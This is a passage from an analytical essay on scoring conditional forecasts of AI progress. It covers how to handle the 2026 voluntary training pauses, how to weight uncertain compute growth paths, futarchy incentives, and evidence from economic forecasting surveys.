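They also tested a seven-variable model of the US economy on data from 1991 to 2007, using the actual interest rate up to two years ahead. For inflation, the conditional forecasts failed an efficiency test at all four horizons, while the unconditional forecasts failed only at one and two quarters ahead. For GDP growth a year ahead, knowing the interest rate reduced the mean squared error by 1.45, compared with the 2.38 implied by the model's own parameters, but this shortfall could easily be chance. Even with 17 years of quarterly data, the results were fairly clear for inflation but vague for growth, and AI forecasters have far less data.

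Berge and colleagues examine revisions, which lets them evaluate forecasts even when interest rates don't follow the assumed path. When forecasters change the interest rate they assume, they should change their other forecasts by the right amount, and the size of the change shouldn't predict later errors. After accounting for the later error in the interest rate, the researchers found no strong evidence of systematic mistakes in the Greenbook or two private surveys. In one weak exception, the Greenbook's unemployment forecast for a year ahead tended to be 0.02 to 0.03 points too high when its assumed policy rate rose by a quarter of a point.

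AI forecasters who update their timelines every few months could try the same test. If capability falls short of the forecast each time they raise their compute assumption, even after adjusting for the compute companies actually used, they are overreacting to news about compute. They would need to record the old and new assumptions with every update.

### Markets that choose a policy

Under futarchy, Hanson's proposal for choosing policies by market prices, a government might adopt a safety rule if traders think an incident is less likely with the rule than without it. One problem, as in the earlier licensing example, is that these prices also reflect why governments adopt a policy. Another is that traders can influence which forecasts become void.

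Suppose the markets put the chance of an incident at 30% with the rule and 80% without it. A trader agrees with the 30% but knows that the 80% should be 40%. The government pays traders according to how much they improve the Brier score of the forecast whose condition is met. If the trader corrects the 80% to 40%, the government still adopts the rule, so the correction is void and the trader earns nothing.

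The trader can do better by lying. They correct the forecast without the rule from 80% to 40%, but also raise the forecast with the rule from 30% to 90%. The government then rejects the rule, so the false 90% forecast is never scored, while the correction earns (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 on average. The government ends up with a 40% risk of an incident instead of 30%.

Traders again do best by forecasting honestly if the government has some chance of choosing each option. Suppose a lottery makes the government follow the markets nine times out of ten and do the opposite otherwise, and the government divides each payment by the probability of the option chosen. The probabilities cancel out, so a trader's expected gain or loss on each forecast is the full amount. An honest trader expects to earn 0.16. A lying trader expects to earn the same 0.16 on the forecast without the rule but lose (0.9 − 0.3)²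 = 0.36 on the forecast with the rule, for a total of −0.20. No payment scheme can make honesty the best strategy if one option has no chance of being chosen, because nobody could check a lie about that option.

A serious drawback is that the government has to choose the policy that looks worse one time in ten, and pay ten times the usual amount when it does. If it chose that policy only 1% of the time, it would have to pay a hundred times the usual amount. Legislatures are no more likely to accept this than the lottery Hanson suggested, and a company that discovers its agents attacking outside systems shouldn't decide at random whether to stop them. Random choice is better suited to smaller decisions. A company could randomly choose which of several low-risk training projects to delay by a month, and it would also learn how such a delay affects progress.

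### The pauses of 2026

The AI Futures Project's 2026 timelines are a good test case because they assume development "going as fast as is technically feasible", and two of the leading companies chose to slow down in August and September 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

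In late September OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

Whether the condition still holds depends on how one reads it:

| Reading of the condition | Did the pauses break it? |
|---|---|
| No leading company slows down by choice | Yes, in August |
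| Voluntary pauses delay progress by less than three months in total | Not in August; the September pause could, if long enough |
| No law or agreement forces companies to slow down | No |
| Companies go as fast as they can with the safeguards they consider necessary | Arguably not |

Taken literally, the condition failed long before August, because companies never have enough money, chips and staff to do everything that is technically feasible. A strict judge would therefore void every forecast that depends on it. Most readers presumably take the condition to mean that nobody deliberately holds AI back for long. A two-week pause hardly matters on that reading, since it is about 1.5% of the time between mid-2026 and the end of 2028.

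The shelved release affects forecasts differently from the paused training. A forecast about when AI will automate research inside a company could still come true with a model the public never sees, but a forecast about the best publicly available model would be directly affected. Shelving a release can also slow later progress by reducing revenue, though probably not by much if a replacement follows soon.

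The forecaster shouldn't decide whether the condition was met. Clark and McCracken (2014), in an earlier version of their paper, describe a similar difficulty at the Federal Reserve. Since 1979, members of its policy committee have published forecasts conditional on "appropriate monetary policy". Each member decides what is appropriate, so an outsider can't tell whether the Fed met the condition, and the public and markets mostly treat the forecasts as unconditional.

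Knowing the outcome can bias a judge who is deciding whether a forecast's condition was met. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of many events whose true chance is 50%. If the judge counts every forecast where the event happens, but excludes half of the others because of a pause, the event will have happened in 67% of the counted cases. The forecaster will then seem overconfident by 13 percentage points instead of 30. An independent judge should therefore rule on the condition at fixed dates, perhaps every quarter, using a log of announced pauses and before seeing the latest capability results.

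### Voiding the forecast or adjusting it

The main reason to void the forecast is that the forecaster made no claim about a world with pauses. To adjust the forecast, someone has to estimate what would have happened without them, which nobody observed. A six-month pause in training may delay progress by less than six months, because researchers can keep working on methods, chips keep arriving, and the company may catch up afterwards. Two reasonable evaluators could estimate the delay at two months and at six, and give the same forecast opposite grades.

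The case for adjusting is that companies paused because their models had become capable enough to cause trouble, so voiding would remove mostly the futures in which AI advanced quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without a pause, a milestone arrives in time in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones. If nobody ever paused, it would arrive in time in 50% of futures. But if companies pause in 60% of fast futures and 10% of slow ones, only 31% of the futures without a pause are fast. The milestone then arrives in time in 38% of the futures without a pause.

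A forecaster who means "if it turns out that nobody pauses" should say 38%, and voiding forecasts whose condition isn't met scores that answer fairly. A forecaster who means "if companies were made to keep going" would be right to say 50%, but would look overconfident on the forecasts that aren't voided. The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" sounds much more like this second, causal claim, so the void rule suits it poorly.

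Short pauses are easy to adjust for. If one company stops training for two weeks, frontier progress is delayed by zero to two weeks, depending on how far ahead of its rivals that company is. A deadline of 31 December 2028 would therefore move to 14 January 2029 at the latest. The adjustment changes the result only if the event happens between those dates, and evaluators can then report the results under both deadlines.

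Forecasts are harder to score when a law meets only part of their condition. Suppose a forecast assumes that a federal statute requiring licences for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP is in force on 1 January 2028, and Congress passes such a statute but delays it until July. A judge could call the condition three-quarters met, and weight the forecast with the law by 0.75 and the forecast without it by 0.25. The forecaster above gave an incident a 20% chance with the law and 60% without it, so if an incident occurred, the score would be 0.75 × ln 0.2 + 0.25 × ln 0.6, or −1.33.

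This is silly if the incident happens in March, when no licensing requirement exists, even though it looks precise. Adding a branch in advance, such as "a law has passed but is not yet in force", works better. Each added branch gives forecasters more questions to answer, so organisers should add branches only for reasonably likely cases.

Adjusting is clearly better than voiding the forecast when a 2026 pause causes a delay of a few weeks. If a pause lasts many months, the adjustment would depend so heavily on the evaluator's guesses that voiding is more honest, unless the forecaster has also published a date for that case. In its next update, the AI Futures Project could give its probability that deliberate pauses will delay progress by more than three months, and its median date if they do.

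## Building uncertainty about inputs into the forecast

A forecaster who gives the probability of a long pause, along with one forecast for a pause and one for no pause, can combine them into an unconditional forecast. Compute is harder to treat this way because it can take any value and changes every year. The forecaster has four main options: draw thousands of possible compute paths at random, weight a few chosen paths, publish the response curve and let readers supply a path, or forecast from the date and leave compute out.

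### Random paths and weighted scenarios

A forecast from random paths takes four steps:

1. Choose a distribution for compute growth, using past growth and known facts such as data centres under construction.
2. Draw a path from it, with a value for every year until the forecast date.
3. Put the path into the response curve and add a random model error of the usual size. If the slope is uncertain, draw that too.
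4. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens.

Drawing whole paths matters because a surprise in one year often continues into the next. Suppose annual compute growth has a standard deviation of 0.15 log10 units. If the surprises are independent, compute after ten years has a standard deviation of 0.47, or a factor of 3. If the first year's surprise repeats every year, the standard deviation is 1.5, or a factor of 32. The true value is probably in between, because companies sign multi-year contracts but can cancel them. A forecaster who thinks that good results attract investment should also correlate high compute with favourable model errors.

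Weighting scenarios is the same method with only a few paths, so the forecaster can do it by hand. Suppose the forecaster sees a 60% chance that compute doubles every six months for the next two years, growing 16-fold, and a 40% chance that it doubles every year, growing fourfold. Also suppose that the response curve has a slope of 1 and the model error has a standard deviation of 0.2 log10 units.

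On the fast path, the curve gives a 16-fold increase in the time horizon, or about 1.2 log10 units. A tenfold increase is 1.0, one standard deviation lower, so the chance of at least a tenfold increase is about 84%. On the slow path, the curve gives about 0.6, which puts a tenfold increase two standard deviations too high, and the chance is about 2%. Overall,

0.6 × 84% + 0.4 × 2% = 51%

One shortcut is to average the two compute paths and run the curve once on that average, which is 0.96 log10 units, or about ninefold growth. The last column of the table shows the result.

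| Growth in time horizon | Fast path | Slow path | Weighted forecast | Average path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4× | over 99% | 50% | 80% | 96% |
| At least 10× | 84% | 2% | 51% | 42% |
| At least 20× | 31% | under 1% | 18% | 4% |

The shortcut distorts the probabilities of extreme outcomes the most. A safety team that has to be ready for a 20-fold increase would hear that the chance is 4%, although the forecaster's own beliefs imply 18%.

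With only two paths, the weighted forecast also makes growth close to eightfold less likely than growth close to fourfold, simply because the forecaster left out all intermediate paths. More paths or random draws would fill the gap. For a yes-or-no input such as a licensing law, two or three scenarios may be enough.

### Readers who supply their own path

Publishing the response curve suits readers who know more about compute than the forecaster does. *GATE* comes with an interactive sandbox that lets users change parameters such as the cost of expanding computing capacity quickly. A simulated planner then chooses the investment path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, so users influence compute mostly indirectly. The planner can also invest much more aggressively than real investors would. Epoch AI itself has expressed doubt about GATE's conclusion that the world should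 invest $25 trillion in AI today.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take a simpler approach in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Users of their web app enter any compute path, in FLOP or 2025 dollars, and it returns the matching path for METR's time horizon. This is very useful for an official comparing two budgets. But readers who want a probability still have to decide how likely each path is, and someone who wants the forecast to give a particular date can look for a path that produces it.

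Many models use a single fixed path, which avoids the choice. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months, the fast path in the example above. It also assumes that the pace of research at a given level of capability rises with the square root of research compute. If research keeps the same share of compute, that pace quadruples in two years, whereas on the slow path it would only double.

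A forecast based only on the date also implicitly assumes that inputs will follow their past trends. According to Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's compute grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025, so the past errors of a trend fitted to those years reflect hardly any effect of a compute slowdown. If compute growth slows, an uncertainty interval based on those errors will be too narrow.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

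Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know how much such a slowdown would delay progress. In their theory, the time horizon h depends on the product of training compute C and the algorithmic multiplier A. Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E, and new ideas may become harder to find as algorithms improve. After an adjustment period, which the paper puts at months, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple r of the growth rate of E. With growth rates measured in logs,

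growth of h = β (growth of C + r × growth of E)

where β is the slope of log h on log C. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, this becomes

growth of h = β (1 + r) × growth of total research compute

Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon. In OpenAI's data the two grew at nearly the same rate, so β (1 + r) is close to 1, as in the two-path example. Since β is about 0.45, r must be about 1.2, which means that extra compute raises the time horizon slightly more through better algorithms than through larger training runs.

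The theory assumes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more compute. In a version of the model that includes human staff and assumes OpenAI's staff will keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than staff. If METR is right that using AI in research caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the theory's assumption may already be false.

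The theory also requires β to be constant, which the researchers tested on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for these constants. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss, which raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

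This is good evidence for a roughly constant β, though it comes from only two families. It provides no information about r, because the algorithms are the same within each family. The claim that slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress depends on the theory and on the two steady trends. Those trends would look the same if algorithms had improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute. In that case, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about 23%.

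The researchers based the forecast on OpenAI's own spending projection up to 2030, as given in a September 2025 news report, and assumed that the projection's final-year growth rate would continue after that. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then much more slowly.

The one-month horizon at 80% success then arrives seven years later than the trend suggests, while the one at 50% success arrives four years later, in 2033. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows. For example, if growth fell to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would be three years late, and one due at the start of 2030 would be six years late.

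The delays would be longer if β fell as compute grew. A curve that allowed this fitted the model families slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation. With that curve, the projected delay in reaching the one-week horizon at 50% success was seven years instead of two.

METR's later measurements make the 2033 date look too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. Even at the old pace of 207 days per doubling, that would happen by April 2028, around the time OpenAI's projected compute growth slows. Starting from 5 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, it would happen by December 2028. Horizons have also doubled faster since 2024, roughly every three to four months.

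The faster growth is also a problem for the theory, which can explain it only if compute growth sped up by the same proportion. Researchers disagree about whether it did, as the dispute about Anthropic showed. Another explanation is that developers got a one-off gain by scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low level. That would bring every milestone forward without changing how growth responds to compute afterwards, so a slowdown in compute growth in 2028 could still cause long delays to later milestones.

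### OpenAI's changing spending plans

The projected compute path has changed as well. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for around $600 billion of compute by 2030. A company presentation from July gives $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). This is 43% more, but part of the increase may be a change of definition, because the July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure". Another report gives $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*).

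None of these totals is directly comparable with the path in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, because they include the computing needed to serve customers and the paper's historical series excludes it. Even the reports from autumn 2025 differed widely. The Decoder, a news site, reported about $350 billion for rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion for reserve servers. Fortune (2025) reported more than $150 billion for computing costs from 2025 through 2030.

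The closest match is probably a figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The article reports that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. Training would cost $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. If the $440 billion covers spending from 2026 onward, about $343 billion is left for 2028 through 2030, which means training spending would grow about 31% a year after 2027.

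Under the larger plan, training spending doubles in 2027 and then grows much more slowly, as in the older projection. This slowdown matters more than the size of the total because the forecast depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI had 43% more research compute in every future year, the time horizon would be about 43% longer, or half a doubling. That would bring a milestone forward by three and a half months at the old pace and by more once growth has slowed, but the higher totals alone don't remove the long delays.

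Planned compute can also shrink before anyone builds it. 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* that the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts and got a total of $614 billion by 2030. This total assumes every contract goes ahead on schedule. Delays to data centres, cancelled projects or changes in hardware orders would reduce or postpone the spending.

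### How well people forecast compute

Compute forecasts have only a short record. The compute predictions in *AI 2027* were mostly on pace after a year, and Cotra's 2020 estimates of spending and hardware prices were close. The size of individual training runs has been harder to predict. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. In 2025 its estimate had barely changed, and it still considered fivefold growth possible for another year or two, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

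Even with this agreement, considerable uncertainty remains. Growth of four times a year compounds to 16-fold over two years, while growth of five times a year compounds to 25-fold. The difference is 0.19 log10 units, nearly as much as the whole model error in the two-path example.

OpenAI's forecasts of its own finances have been much less stable. Its expected cash burn for 2026 was about $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion that autumn and $25 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder. By December 2026 the company was on track to burn $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

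Cash burn exaggerates the error because it is the difference between two large numbers. Adding revenue back gives a rough figure for total cash costs. OpenAI had forecast $30 billion of revenue for 2026 and now expects $35 billion, according to IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026). Its forecast of total costs would then have risen from about $55 billion to $80 billion, or by 45%. Not all of this spending is on compute, but the increase suggests that a company forecasting its own spending less than a year ahead can be wrong by a factor of almost 1.5. An outsider forecasting compute several years ahead should allow for a considerably larger error.

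Epoch AI gives a reason to expect slower growth than the trend. Investors don't know what returns to expect, so they prefer to increase spending in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results before continuing. Larger projects also have longer lead times, the time between planning a new model and deploying it:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
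|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for results. If OpenAI kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2 times a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

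The direction of this argument is convincing, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years is typical. Epoch AI also allows that each tenfold increase might add only four months to the wait, though there it compares this with eight months, not the year it gives elsewhere. The argument is about a company's total stock of compute, but a company could keep increasing its largest training run for a while by moving computers from other uses.

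So far, OpenAI's plans show no slowdown before 2028. If its compute spending grew 2.2 times a year from $13 billion around mid-2025, it would reach about $63 billion two years later, and the company expected to spend that much on training alone in 2027. Its plans for the years after 2027 fit the lead-time argument much better.

Long lead times also make compute easier to forecast a year or two ahead. A company can't use a large data centre in 2028 that nobody has started to build by 2027, so current construction puts a rough ceiling on compute. It doesn't set a similar floor, because projects can be delayed or cancelled. A forecaster drawing compute paths should therefore allow more room below the announced plans than above them in the near term, and widen the distribution in both directions for later years.

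### What forecasters reveal when they report their inputs

The European Central Bank asks professional forecasters to predict inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. It also asks what they assumed about the oil price, exchange rate, interest rate and wage growth. Glas and Heinisch (2021), in *Conditional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used these answers to study how errors in the assumptions affect the forecasts. Their data covered 72 survey rounds from 2002 to 2019, with 89 forecasters and roughly 6,000 forecasts for each outcome.

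Errors in the oil price mattered most for inflation, while errors in the interest rate mattered most for growth and unemployment. The researchers estimated how much smaller the root mean square errors would have been if every input assumption had been right. But their calculation appears to leave out the part of the errors that the regression can't explain, which makes the improvement look too large. The last column of the table gives a rougher but more cautious estimate, based on the share of the variation that the input errors explain on their own.

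| Outcome | Variation in errors explained by input errors | Reduction in error, as reported | Reduction implied by the explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 59% | about 50% | 36% |
| GDP growth | 38% | about 40% | 21% |
| Unemployment | 35% | about 40% | 19% |

Even the lower figures are large, and nobody could have calculated them if the survey had asked only for the final forecasts. But they may overstate how much better forecasts of the inputs would help, because an input can depend on the outcome being forecast, as compute can depend on capability. A central bank may cut interest rates because growth is weak, so a forecaster who fails to foresee a recession will also get the interest rate wrong. *Conditional Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts* (Glas and Heinisch, 2022), a later version of the paper, therefore advises readers to treat the estimates as correlations.

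Reported inputs can also show what response curve forecasters assume. When the forecasters in the survey raised their oil price assumption by $10, they raised their inflation forecast by about 0.16 percentage points on average. When oil turned out $10 cheaper than they had assumed, inflation was about 0.27 points lower than they had forecast. So they may have reacted too little to news about oil, although other surprises could have affected inflation at the same time.

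Such relations can change, however. In the journal version, *Conditional Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts*, Glas and Heinisch (2023) find that errors in forecasts of wage growth and GDP growth moved closely together only while interest rates were at their effective lower limit.

The survey has two shortcomings that an AI survey could avoid. It collects probability distributions for the economic outcomes but only single numbers for the inputs, so nobody can check whether a forecaster's uncertainty about inflation includes enough uncertainty about oil. Participants also gave only 59% of the possible answers on wage growth, compared with around 90% or more for the other inputs. Nine institutions never answered that question, perhaps because wages weren't part of their main work. An AI survey would need to ask about inputs that its participants think about. Many experts on AI capabilities may have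 a view on total spending but not on the FLOP of the largest training run.

### The objection that input probabilities are guesses

A sceptic might say that the 60% in the two-path example is made up, that the resulting 51% looks more scientific than it is, and that it would be more honest to state the assumption and let the forecast depend on it. This is a fair complaint about how people present such numbers. Each 10-percentage-point change in the probability of the fast path moves the forecast by about 8 points, so a reader who sees only the 51% can't tell how much of it comes from judgement.

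But a forecaster who assumes only the fast path is also guessing, because they give that path a probability of 100% and set the variance of compute to zero. Readers who need an unconditional forecast will read the 84% as one, even though it leaves out the slow path.

A rough guess at the probability of the fast path is usually better than treating that path as certain. If the fast path is really 60% likely, a forecast of 84%, which assumes it is certain, makes the Brier score worse by 0.107 on average. Guessing 40% for the fast path gives a forecast of 35%, and guessing 80% gives 68%. Both guesses are off by 20 percentage points, but each makes the score worse by only about 0.027, a quarter as much.

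A distribution can also be worse than a fixed path. In this example, the penalty grows with the square of the error in the probability given to the fast path. If the true probability of that path is above 80%, a forecaster who assumes it will happen therefore does better than one who gives it a 60% chance. When contracts and construction make fast growth almost certain for the next year, adding a slow scenario out of caution improves the forecast little, and giving it too much weight would make the forecast worse.

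Forecasters can use past errors to replace some of the guesswork. A 45% miss in less than a year, or about 0.16 log10 units, is a starting point for estimating how wrong one company's spending plans might be, although one case can't show what is typical. Forecasters can also ask other people for their probabilities and publish the range of results. Past frequencies help much less with laws and wars, so forecasters have to rely mainly on judgement. In those cases, the best safeguard is to publish the result for each scenario beside the overall forecast, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

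### Three scores to publish

Forecasters who want others to be able to check their work should publish their distribution for compute, the response curve and the overall forecast together. They should also publish a forecast from the date alone as a baseline. Once the outcome is known, an evaluator can give three scores:

- the score of the forecast as issued
- the score of the same model with the realised inputs
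- the score of the date-only baseline

Suppose compute in the two-path example grows fourfold and the time horizon grows eightfold. The baseline has the same model error and extends a trend in which compute grew along the fast path. The event being forecast is an increase of at least tenfold in the time horizon, which doesn't happen.

| | Forecast for the event | Brier score | Central forecast | Miss in log10 units |
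|---|---|---|---|---|
| As issued | 51% | 0.26 | 10.4× | +0.11 |
| With realised compute | 2% | under 0.01 | 4× | −0.30 |
| From the date alone | 84% | 0.71 | 16× | +0.30 |

The issued forecast clearly beats the baseline because it gave substantial weight to the slow path. With realised compute, the Brier score is almost perfect even though the curve predicted only half of the actual growth, so evaluators should also report how far each forecast missed. Here the misses show that the curve was too low and that the weight on the fast path raised the issued forecast, which offset most of the error.

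The score as issued should come first, because it measures the forecast readers had. The score with realised compute is mainly useful to the forecaster and doesn't belong in the same ranking. A single outcome could favour any of the three by luck, so evaluators need to repeat the comparison for several dates and, where possible, several developers.

Forecasters also have to specify the baseline in advance, because a trend depends heavily on the years used to fit it. A doubling time of 207 days gives 11.5-fold growth in two years, while a doubling time of four months gives 64-fold growth. Someone who chose between these baselines after seeing the results could make almost any forecast look good by comparison.
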